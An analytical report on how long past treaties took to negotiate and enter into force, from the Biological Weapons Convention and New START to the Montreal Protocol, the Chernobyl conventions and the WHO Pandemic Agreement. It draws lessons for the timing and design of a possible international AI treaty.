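The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member could veto any investigation of itself. The convention required parties to destroy their stocks within nine months of its entry into force, and the United States checked this by having department heads certify that their own departments had complied. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then ran a large secret weapons program in breach of it. Governments agreed in 1986 to exchange data, and in 1991 asked experts to study possible verification measures. In 1994 they set up a group to draft a binding addition to the convention, but this did not lead to a verification system.

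The comprehensive test ban treaty has a verification system but is not in force. It can take effect only once 44 named states have all ratified it. In November 2025, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, 178 countries had ratified it, but nine of the 44 had not. The United States is one of the nine, because the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

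The organization preparing to run the treaty, based in Vienna, has built most of the monitoring network even though the treaty is not in force. The network is meant to have 321 stations to detect signs of a nuclear explosion. By June 2025, 301 were in place and 292 were certified (CTBTO, 2025). The organization's annual report treats keeping the network running over the long term as a central task, more than finishing it (CTBTO, 2026). So governments can build verification before a treaty binds anyone, if they will pay for it. But the network took most of three decades to build, and the organization can only rehearse on-site inspections, which are also part of the system, until the treaty enters into force.

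### Whether urgency would have made them faster

Treaties can take less time than these durations suggest, because governments were often in no hurry. Nixon sent the Biological Weapons Convention to the Senate in August 1972, but the Foreign Relations Committee held it back over a dispute about herbicides and riot-control agents, which belonged to a different treaty. The Senate approved it unanimously in December 1974, after 28 months of delay that had almost nothing to do with biological weapons. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing START I, and ratification had to wait while its successors became parties in its place.

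The central bargains were often quick once the superpowers wanted the same thing. They agreed on the test ban in ten days and on the biological weapons ban in about four months. The NPT stalled for years over a proposed nuclear force shared among NATO allies. American and Soviet officials began private talks in the autumn of 1966 and had tentatively agreed on the basic provisions by the end of the year. The two countries submitted identical drafts after another eight months, largely spent consulting America's allies. Satisfying the countries without nuclear weapons took most of another year and led to a series of revisions. The text that went to the UN General Assembly's committee in May 1968 was the seventh version. If an AI agreement needed only the United States and China at first, the time the superpowers took to agree with each other might be a better guide than the length of the full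 negotiations.

However, none of those three bargains required the superpowers to admit inspectors to their own weapons sites, and the record on inspections is less encouraging. Nuclear testing was an urgent issue. Fallout had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and the UN General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on the subject. The missile crisis then frightened both leaders and made them keener to agree on something. Even so, they agreed only on the part of the test ban that didn't need inspections, because underground explosions were still hard to tell from earthquakes and Khrushchev was still worried about spies.

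Among treaties that have led to on-site inspections under rules in their text, only New START took less than six years to negotiate. The comprehensive test ban is a partial counterexample. An American participant interviewed by ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, dated the serious negotiations from 1994 to September 1996. In that time, governments agreed on a global monitoring system and rules for on-site inspection. But scientists had been studying how to detect nuclear tests since the 1950s, and New START's negotiators likewise had START I to work from. Both cases suggest that negotiators can reach a verified agreement in one to three years if most of the technical problems are already solved.

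That seems a reasonable lower estimate for a treaty with inspections, though not a firm one. New START had presidential backing and a deadline, but missing the deadline was no disaster. Governments facing an obvious emergency might considerably shorten the year of talks and the ten months of ratification. But they might also be less willing to compromise. A country that believed it was about to win a race to superintelligence would have a strong reason to draw out the talks, and none of the nine treaties shows how a government behaves when a few months' delay could decide the outcome.

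### The treaties in 2026

None of the four bilateral treaties is still in force. SALT I was only an interim agreement, and START I expired in 2009. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. New START expired on 5 February 2026, exactly 15 years after it took effect. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had not responded to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally, and that the two countries now have no binding limits on the strategic weapons they deploy. The Partial Test Ban, the NPT and the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which are open to all countries, remain in force and have no expiry date.

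Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The article does identify a possible opening, because Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The association, which campaigns for arms control, is more pessimistic in its editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), which notes that there are still no negotiations with Russia or China, and that the five recognized nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

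By the table's definitions, a successor to New START has been proposed, but talks have not started. Averre (2026) notes in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* that the United States, Russia and China would first have to decide what to negotiate about, which Obama and Medvedev had settled within months. The three countries also have no earlier three-way treaty on their arsenals to copy, so the nine years it took to negotiate START I may be a better guide to a deal that includes China than the one year it took to negotiate its replacement, New START.

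## How long environmental treaties took

Environmental treaties raise less fear of spying and surprise attack than arms treaties, but they usually need far more countries to agree. The seven treaties below took between three and about 20 years to go from first talks to taking legal effect. Governments have been negotiating an eighth, on plastic pollution, for four years without agreeing on a text.

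| Treaty | Proposal | Start of talks | Signature | Entry into force | First required report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | May 1981 | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | Left to later meetings |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983 (renewed March 1985) | 1983 (resumed December 1986) | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1989 |
| UN climate convention | December 1990 | February 1991 | June 1992 | March 1994 | September 1994 |
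| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | August 1995 | March 1998 | February 2005 | January 2007 |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | May 2012 | April 2016 | November 2016 | December 2024 |
| Minamata Convention | February 2009 | June 2010 | October 2013 | August 2017 | December 2019 |
| High Seas Treaty | 2004 | 2006 (treaty conference September 2018) | September 2023 | January 2026 | None yet |
| Plastics treaty | March 2022 | November 2022 | None | None | None |

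The table uses the dates that histories of these treaties usually give for Paris and Minamata, for the start of the Kyoto, high seas and plastics talks, and for the reporting deadlines. The last column shows when countries first had to report on themselves, which is a much weaker check than an inspection.

| Treaty | What it does | Talks to signature | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
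| Vienna Convention | Commits countries to research and cooperation on the ozone layer | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 6 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Limits chemicals that destroy ozone | About 4 years (9 months from December 1986) | 1 year 3 months |
| UN climate convention | Sets general aims and duties on climate change | 1 year 4 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | Set binding emission limits for industrialized countries | 2 years 7 months | 6 years 11 months |
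| Paris Agreement | Has every country set its own emission target | 3 years 11 months | 6 months |
| Minamata Convention | Restricts mercury | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 10 months |
| High Seas Treaty | Protects marine life outside national waters | About 17 years (5 from the treaty conference) | 2 years 4 months |

### Aims first, limits later

For both ozone and climate, governments first agreed on a *framework convention*, which contained aims and institutions but few firm limits, and negotiated the limits later in separate treaties, usually called protocols. According to Villalobos and Maas in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a framework usually states an objective, commits its members to broad duties such as taking "measures" against the problem, and creates a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties. A country generally has to join the framework before it can join a protocol,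 but it can join the framework alone.

The method lets governments reach an agreement while they still disagree about limits. In January 1985 the United States wanted a protocol that would let each country choose among several ways of cutting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. The European Economic Community wanted a cap on production capacity. The UN Environment Programme's *Final Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1985) records the American objection that the cap was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect. Two months later the governments adopted the Vienna Convention without limits on CFCs.

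Once a protocol exists, its members may be able to tighten it without a new treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, they can *adjust* the limits on chemicals it already covers. An adjustment binds every member six months after official notice, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which countries have to ratify. UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* lists six rounds of adjustments between 1990 and 2018, all of which took effect the year after the parties agreed on them. Five amendments took two to three years to take effect.

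The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to cut their CFC use by 20% by 1994 and by half later in the decade. In 1992, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the parties decided to end CFC production in those countries by 1996. The parties to an AI treaty could similarly lower a cap on training compute as algorithms improved, and such a change might take effect quickly enough to matter even in a fast takeoff. But the treaty would already have to be in force, and its members would still have to agree on the change. The parties to the Montreal Protocol discussed one group of chemicals, the hydrofluorocarbons, for six years before they agreed even on a path to an amendment.

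Leaving specific limits out of a treaty may not get it signed much sooner. The Minamata Convention included limits, such as a 2020 phase-out date for many products containing mercury. It took 3 years 4 months from first talks to signature, only two months longer than the Vienna Convention, which had no limits. This is only one pair of treaties, and mercury may have been an easier subject than the ozone layer.

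### Montreal in nine months

Negotiators opened talks on the Montreal Protocol in Geneva on 1 December 1986, and governments adopted the text on 16 September 1987. These nine months followed years of preparation, as did the ten days in Moscow that produced the Partial Test Ban Treaty. By October 1983 governments were commenting on a Nordic proposal to control CFCs. When they adopted the Vienna Convention without such controls, the United States and its allies introduced a last-minute resolution that set 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. The resolution passed, although European industry opposed it and many governments were unenthusiastic, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019).

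UNEP then held workshops on the costs and effects of possible controls, while scientists reported that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring. When the talks resumed, delegates worked from the fifth revised draft of a protocol. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records that the United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of perhaps 95%, while the European Community wanted to start with a freeze on the two main CFCs and review the matter later. The Europeans also asked to postpone the next session from February to April, and the Soviet Union wanted to wait until at least June, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients*. The session went ahead in February, followed by another in April, informal consultations in June and July, and the final conference in September.

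The hardest dispute was over what to limit. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated this part of the text for the United States, told ADST that European companies exported about 40% of their production. If the protocol limited only production, they could keep supplying Europe by cutting exports, and importing countries would bear the shortage. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission worked out that the protocol could limit both production and consumption. Neither was authorized to propose this, so they got a Swedish delegate to do it. The EPA still objected, and Reinstein overrode it only during the final session.

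Several features of the ozone problem made a quick deal possible. The initial negotiations covered eight chemicals, and industrialized countries made almost all of the supply and used about 90% of it. A bargain between the United States and the European Community therefore settled most of the important issues. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and a few other developing countries attended the first session, but China and India did not. Reinstein exaggerated only slightly in remembering developing countries as basically absent. The protocol gave developing countries a ten-year grace period as long as their use per person stayed low.

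Substitutes for CFCs were also in sight. The American company DuPont was among those working on them, while the British company ICI didn't have any yet, which helps explain why the United States and Europe disagreed. The limits on CFCs then gave industry a reason to finish developing the substitutes.

The negotiators also made it unprofitable to stay out. The protocol banned trade in the chemicals with countries that didn't join, and provided for restrictions on products containing them. Otherwise a country such as South Korea could have kept using the old, cheaper chemicals and undercut American refrigerator makers. According to Reinstein, the parties never had to impose the restrictions, because everybody eventually joined.

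Finally, the Montreal Protocol had a start date, 1 January 1989, and a low threshold for meeting it. NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* gives the condition as 11 ratifications from countries or regional organizations representing two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The Vienna Convention also needed enough ratifications to take effect. Only seven countries had ratified it by December 1986, 21 months after it opened for signature, but it took effect in September 1988, in time for the protocol. Governments probably ratified the convention faster once the protocol depended on it.

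Like CFCs, advanced AI has few producers, and limits on chip sales could serve as the trade measure. Substitutes are harder to find. Narrower AI systems might replace more general ones for some purposes, but a company that expects to build superintelligence is unlikely to consider them equally good.

### Why Kyoto took seven years and Paris eleven months

The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement each needed 55 ratifications covering 55% of emissions to take effect, but Kyoto counted only the carbon dioxide that industrialized countries had emitted in 1990, because only those countries had binding limits. The Kyoto conference adopted the protocol on 11 December 1997, and the protocol took effect more than seven years later, on 16 February 2005 (United Nations, 2008).

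The United States accounted for more than a third of the emissions that counted toward the 55% the Kyoto Protocol needed to take effect. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any climate agreement that limited American emissions but not those of developing countries. President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Australia stayed out too at first. *Kyoto Protocol*, an encyclopedia entry, dates its ratification to December 2007. Enough countries had ratified by 2002, but without the United States they could reach 55% of emissions only if Russia joined. Russia ratified in November 2004, after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russian entry into the World Trade Organization. Many observers thought the two were connected.

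Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it took effect on 4 November 2016. Its threshold for taking effect counted the whole world's emissions, so China and India could help meet it. China and the United States, which together produced nearly 40% of those emissions, joined on the same day in September 2016. India and the European Union followed in early October. The agreement took effect 30 days after countries met the threshold, compared with 90 days for Kyoto.

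Ratifying was also easier because the agreement required less. Each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it, which was part of the reason President Obama could join without going to the Senate. Governments also hurried because the US election was due on 8 November and Donald Trump had promised to take the country out. Once the agreement was in force, no member could give notice of withdrawal for three years, and leaving would take another year after that. These rules kept the United States in until November 2020. It rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

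An AI treaty might sensibly require ratification by countries that hold a certain share of the world's compute, since limits that left out the largest holders would achieve little. But such a threshold could give one country a veto, as the Kyoto Protocol's nearly gave Russia.

Ratification thresholds that count only countries avoid the veto but can still be slow to meet. The Minamata Convention needed 50 ratifications and took almost four years to get them. The High Seas Treaty needed 60, and took effect 120 days after the last of them. IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026) reports that governments talked for almost two decades before adopting the treaty in June 2023, and that it had 83 parties by the day it took effect. The United Nations has scheduled the first conference of the parties for January 2027, a year after entry into force. That conference will have to get the treaty's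 institutions working.

### The plastics talks

Work on a plastics treaty began in 2022 with a two-year timeline, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Jendrischik's *Plastikabkommen* (2026) reports that the rounds meant to finish it, in Busan in 2024 and Geneva in 2025, ended without agreement. Negotiations are due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

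Countries mainly disagree about whether the treaty should limit plastic production. About 100 countries want it to address the growth in production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press story of 5 December 2026, reports that the chair, Julio Cordano, has written a guide for negotiators that includes wording to leave out production limits. Cordano thinks the differences can be resolved. Juan Carlos Monterrey, a former negotiator for Panama, fears the guide takes negotiators further from a treaty.

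The ozone negotiators also had a target of about two years, and they met it. The main difference may be that the United States, a major producer, pushed for limits on CFCs but is resisting limits on plastic. A deadline has little effect on a government that would rather have no treaty than the one on offer.

### A framework convention for AI

Villalobos and Maas conclude that a framework convention may be the most workable way to govern AI internationally. They worry that the United States and its allies will otherwise write one set of rules while China leads a coalition of excluded countries in writing another. Both sides might accept a single convention with broad duties on safety and on sharing the benefits of AI, then negotiate a protocol on testing models later. Leaving the details for later would also give governments time to learn what AI can do, whereas a rushed treaty might lock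 in bad rules for decades. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) also proposes adopting a framework quickly.

Villalobos and Maas take seriously the objection that a framework postpones the obligations that matter. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN's climate convention, and the Paris Agreement took effect 22 years after it. Two protocols to the UN's biodiversity convention took effect 10 and 21 years after that convention. The Montreal Protocol is the exception to these long delays. AI may present more immediate risks than climate change. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom they cite, argues that governments choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so negotiations on any specific protocol are likely to be long and difficult too. Some countries may also join the framework and then refuse the protocols.

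Villalobos and Maas reply that the convention should be a hybrid, with precise obligations wherever governments already agree, such as bans on certain dangerous kinds of AI, and the rest left for later. An existing or new institution would start verifying compliance immediately. If that proved politically impossible, the convention could set up a basic verification system that the conference of the parties could develop without a new protocol. The convention would also list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and could make access to markets or to some of AI's benefits depend on compliance.

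Negotiations would take less time if governments already agreed on some limits for AI, but there is little evidence that they do. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions in favor of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and to a growing view that some kinds of AI should be off limits. A government can support both without agreeing on which training runs to forbid. If the United States and China did agree on that, a short treaty containing only those limits might take less time than a convention that also covered benefit-sharing and research.

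The better argument for a framework is that it could create a working institution, with power to adjust limits, before anyone needs it. Governments would have to start early, because even the climate convention, the fastest framework here, took just over three years from its first negotiating session to entry into force. Negotiators finished the text in the first 15 months.

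## Agreements made after crises, from the 1963 hotline to COVID-19

If governments don't start early, a frightening AI incident might still hurry them, as crises sometimes have. Just under eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. Five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents. But the main treaty to come out of COVID-19 still isn't open for signature, almost seven years after the pandemic began.

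| Agreement | Proposal | Start of talks | Signature | Entry into force | First use or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | December 1962 | December 1962 | June 1963 | June 1963 | August 1963 |
| Nuclear accidents agreement | November 1969 | November 1969 | September 1971 | September 1971 | No inspections |
| Incidents at sea agreement | April 1968 | October 1971 | May 1972 | May 1972 | Yearly meetings of the two navies |
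| Nuclear risk reduction centers | November 1985 | May 1986 | September 1987 | September 1987 | Spring 1988 |
| Early Notification Convention | May 1986 | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | No inspections |
| Assistance Convention | May 1986 | July 1986 | September 1986 | February 1987 | No inspections |
| Amended health regulations | January 2022 | November 2022 | Adopted June 2024 | September 2025 | Countries report on themselves |
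| Pandemic Agreement | November 2020 | February 2022 | Adopted May 2025, not yet open for signature | Not in force | None |

For the agreements of 1971, 1972 and 1987, and for the start of the health talks, these are the dates that histories usually give.

### A line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had no quick way to reach each other. The Americans took more than 12 hours to process one message from Khrushchev, according to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013). *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes Kennedy's advisers puzzling over contradictory letters from Khrushchev while the two leaders improvised other channels. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles, he announced it on Radio Moscow (DW, *Ukraine war*).

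The idea of a direct link was several years old by then. Miller mentions an unsuccessful proposal in 1958, and PNND, a network of parliamentarians, traces drafts back to 1954. According to a State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, an American draft treaty in April 1962 proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government. The Soviet draft had nothing on the subject, but in July, three months before the crisis, Moscow amended it to ask for much the same thing. Both governments had made the idea part of a plan for general and complete disarmament, though, and the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest.

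On 12 December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a list of ways to reduce the risk of war, including a direct communications link, and stressed that governments could adopt them separately. The Soviet Union accepted the link the following April, and the two countries signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963. It took effect the same day, without going to a legislature. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, committed them to set up the link "as soon as technically feasible". The hotline opened ten weeks later, on 30 August.

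The hotline used simple equipment. Teleprinters in each capital exchanged written messages over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government maintained its own end and could test the line by sending a message. Neither gave up any weapons or admitted inspectors. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward".

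The leaders first used the hotline in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbors. According to the State Department, the United States used it to prevent a misunderstanding about American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. In Miller's account, however, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, complained that President Johnson's information about a halt in the fighting was wrong, and warned that Israel's actions "may bring us into a clash". Johnson responded by sending the fleet closer to Syria. Israel stopped fighting soon afterwards and the superpowers stayed out of the war, but during the crisis both had applied pressure as well as explained themselves.

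Washington and Moscow used the hotline again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, although the most alarming Soviet message, which led the United States to raise its nuclear alert level, went through the Soviet ambassador. President Carter claimed to have used the hotline to send a very tough message after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, but Soviet troops stayed for nine years. Miller regards the hotline as a desirable insurance policy rather than a solution, since a government can use it to mislead, and it only helps if each side believes the other wants to end the crisis. Its designers also did not build it to survive a nuclear war, when leaders might need it most.

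The best evidence that the missile crisis made a difference is that the United States and China, without such a crisis, took nearly three decades to set up a similar link, by Miller's count.

### Three later agreements between the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union made three more agreements of this kind during the Cold War, none of them immediately after a crisis.

The accidents agreement of 30 September 1971 came out of the SALT talks. Each country promised to tell the other at once about any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of missile tests that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other. The negotiators finished it in 22 months, eight months before SALT I. On the same day, the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline, which began working in 1978, more than six years later. The original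 teleprinter hotline had taken ten weeks, though teleprinters are easier to install than satellite equipment.

The incidents at sea agreement dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, pilots flew low over the other side's ships, and one American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in the Sea of Japan in May 1967. The United States proposed talks in April 1968. Moscow took two and a half years to agree to them, and the first session began in October 1971. The navies then took only seven months to write rules against dangerous maneuvers and mock attacks. They left out a fixed minimum distance between ships because they couldn't agree on one.

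The nuclear risk reduction centers grew out of a more ambitious proposal by William Ury, an American negotiation specialist. He proposed an institution devoted to preventing nuclear war, whose staff would exchange information every day and deal with problems before they reached heads of government. At a summit in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to have experts study such centers. In September 1987, the two countries agreed to set up one center in each capital, with a dedicated link between them. The centers opened the next spring and later became part of the verification system for the INF Treaty and START I, carrying many of the notifications those treaties required.

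Comparing the hotline with the incidents at sea agreement suggests that a shock mainly shortens the wait before serious talks. Moscow took four months to respond favorably to the American proposal for a hotline, but 31 months to do so for the proposal for naval rules. Once Moscow had agreed to the idea, the hotline took 11 weeks to negotiate and the naval rules took seven months of meetings.

### Two conventions five months after Chernobyl

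The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union made no public statement until 28 April, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. According to the IAEA's record of a special session that September, one delegate complained mildly that the delay had made it harder for governments to protect their populations.

Both sides of the Cold War wanted an agreement almost immediately after the Chernobyl accident. The leaders of seven large Western economies called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents on 5 May, and Gorbachev called for an international warning system on 14 May. The IAEA's board asked for draft texts a week later. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) reports that experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on two texts by 15 August.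 The IAEA's members adopted both texts on 26 September, exactly five months after the accident.

The Early Notification Convention requires a country to report a serious accident "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, to other countries that the radiation might reach. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then other information that would help them limit the harm. The Assistance Convention sets out how countries can ask for and offer help, but leaves each country free to decide whether it can provide any.

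The experts also wrote the conventions to take effect quickly. Each would enter into force 30 days after only three countries had consented. A country could consent just by signing, or could apply the convention provisionally in the meantime. The Early Notification Convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties.

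A higher ratification threshold can delay an agreement even when a crisis speeds up the negotiation. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing 269 people, members of the UN's civil aviation body took eight months to adopt an amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft. It needed 102 ratifications and did not take effect until October 1998.

Three countries could be enough for the Early Notification Convention because a promise to report accidents is useful between any two neighbors. But a country would probably not accept a limit on AI training until its main rivals had.

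After Chernobyl, the negotiators in 1986 turned existing recommendations into binding law, which is easier than inventing the rules. The Assistance Convention refers to the IAEA's earlier guidelines on mutual help in emergencies, and the agency had also published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents. This work followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had not been serious enough to produce a treaty. The secretariat also had working drafts ready for the experts, and the IAEA later published them alongside the final texts.

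Under the conventions, countries must report only releases that cross a border, or may do so, and that could affect safety in another country (Flakus and Johnson, *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety*, 1998). They don't have to report a reactor accident whose effects stay at home. An AI agreement with the same scope might not cover a company that lost control of a system inside its own data center, which could be exactly the warning that other governments needed. The list of facilities also doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though countries "may" report other accidents if they wish.

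The conventions also did not settle who would pay for the damage or how safely countries had to run their reactors. A protocol linking the existing liability treaties dates from 1988 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019), and governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until June 1994.

There are also no inspectors to check that states meet their duty to notify. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to be dangerous, so the convention may not have applied, but it gave other governments no way to find out what had happened.

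### Money within months of COVID-19

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Twelve weeks later, on 24 April, it launched a partnership with governments, charities and existing health funds to develop and share out tests, treatments and vaccines. A pledging conference on 4 May raised €7.4 billion. The partnership's vaccine scheme, COVAX, was to buy doses for rich and poor countries together, and 156 economies had joined by late September.

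COVAX did not require a new treaty. Organizations that had spent years buying and funding vaccines could take on the work, and countries joined through pledges and purchase contracts. Joining did not stop a government from buying vaccines for itself, and the richest countries bought most of the early supply directly from manufacturers. COVAX made its first delivery, to Ghana, on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022.

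That is still fast for an international scheme of this size. But COVAX was quick partly because it left rich countries free to put themselves first. This problem later held up governments when they tried to write binding rules for the next pandemic.

### The health regulations

Governments already had binding rules on disease outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, and amending them was easier than agreeing on a new treaty. South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, explains that amendments bind every WHO member that doesn't object by a deadline. An ordinary treaty binds only the countries that choose to join it.

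Even so, the amendments to the International Health Regulations took over four years from the declaration of the COVID-19 emergency to adoption on 1 June 2024. Two of those years were spent in intense negotiation, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to coordinate funding. They entered into force on 19 September 2025, though the United States and a few other countries rejected them.

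An earlier revision followed the SARS outbreak of 2003 more quickly. Governments adopted it on 23 May 2005, a little over two years after WHO's global alert about the disease, but they had been working on a revision since 1995. According to the dates in the Bahraini Ministry of Health's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, that revision then took just over two years to enter into force, while the 2024 amendments took under 16 months. In 2022 governments had cut the waiting period from 24 months to 12, counted from the official notice of an amendment. This change sped up the entry into force of later amendments on any subject, but it did not help governments agree on them.

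### A pandemic treaty with a missing part

Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. WHO's members agreed to negotiate one in December 2021, began in February 2022, and missed a deadline in May 2024. Greenup and Morich (2025), in *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted*, describe the final push in April 2025, when delegates worked overnight into a Saturday morning and still disagreed about whether governments could compel companies to share their manufacturing know-how. They resolved this a few days later with a footnote defining the phrase "as mutually agreed". Slovakia then unexpectedly demanded a vote, which went 124 to 0 in favor of the agreement, with 11 abstentions. The full assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025. The United States, which was leaving WHO, had stayed away from the last rounds of negotiations.

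The agreement could pass because negotiators had taken out the hardest part, the rules on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. Companies need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus to make vaccines and tests. The countries where the virus appears may be poor, and after COVID-19 many of them don't want to hand over samples and then be among the last to get doses. The adopted text establishes the principle that in a pandemic, participating manufacturers will make a target of 20% of their production available to WHO, at least half of it free. Negotiators moved the details of access, contracts and tracking to an annex, which Think Global Health explained as a way to save the less contentious parts.

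The Pandemic Agreement resembles the framework conventions used for ozone and climate, except that governments can't sign it until they have adopted the annex. Third World Network's *Pandemic Agreement Adopted by Vote; All Eyes on PABS Annex* (2025) calls this two-part adoption highly unusual in international law. It protects the countries that care most about benefits, because other governments can't accept the rest of the agreement and drop the annex, but it also means that a dispute over the annex can delay the whole agreement.

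Talks on the annex began in July 2025, with a deadline of May 2026. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the main dispute as how much a company must promise before it gets access to pathogen material and data. The African countries want the country or region where a pathogen appears to keep the material and data, and they want companies to accept legal obligations early. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases, with lighter terms for some users. It worries that strict contracts would slow research and drive companies to go around the system. More than 80 countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025, so a lack of text was no longer the main problem. The negotiators missed the deadline, and on 22 May 2026 WHO's members gave them another year.

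The talks now show little sign of crisis. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegations at the September 2026 session agreed that they had no reason to rush, given the stakes. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), published the same month, one of the agreement's architects warned about delay. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the African countries repeated their core position at the start of the November session, while WHO's director-general urged delegates to accept a workable system rather than a perfect one. The delegates finished the session without an annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027.

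No country can ratify the WHO Pandemic Agreement yet, because it won't open for signature until its annex is adopted. It will then take effect 30 days after the 60th ratification, according to WHO. If the annex is adopted in May 2027 and ratification is as quick as it was for the Paris Agreement, the treaty could take effect around the end of that year. At the pace of the Minamata Convention, it would take effect in 2031, eleven years after COVID-19 began.

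### Why the same crisis produced both quick and slow agreements

Each of the three crises led to quick agreement on some things and slow agreement on others, so the size of a shock alone can't explain these differences.

| Crisis | Agreed quickly | Took longer |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline: 8 months | Notice of some missile tests: 9 years |
| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | Notification and assistance: 5 months | Liability protocol: over 2 years. Reactor safety convention: 8 years |
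| COVID-19, from January 2020 | Pooled funding: 3 months | Amended regulations: over 4 years. Pandemic Agreement: over 5 years. Annex: unfinished |

The quick agreements required little of the parties. Governments promised to pass on information, or gave as much money or help as they chose. In its December 1962 paper, the United States also proposed observation posts and advance notice of large military movements, which would have revealed more about each side's forces, but the Soviet Union accepted only the communications link.

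None of the slow agreements in the table involved foreign inspectors, so fear of inspection can't have delayed them. Disputes over who gets what seem to be enough to delay an agreement. The pandemic annex has a close precedent in the rules for sharing influenza viruses. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in early 2007 because it expected to be unable to afford the vaccines made from them. WHO's members took until May 2011 to agree on a system for influenza alone, and most of that system was not legally binding.

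Drafts helped after Chernobyl and SARS, when governments could pick up work begun years earlier. They have helped less with the annex. The influenza rules offered a model, and several groups of countries have written detailed texts, but those texts propose different systems. A draft saves time when governments have already decided what they want from it. It is difficult to say how much each factor contributes, because there are so few cases and the agreements that require little of governments are also the most likely to have drafts.

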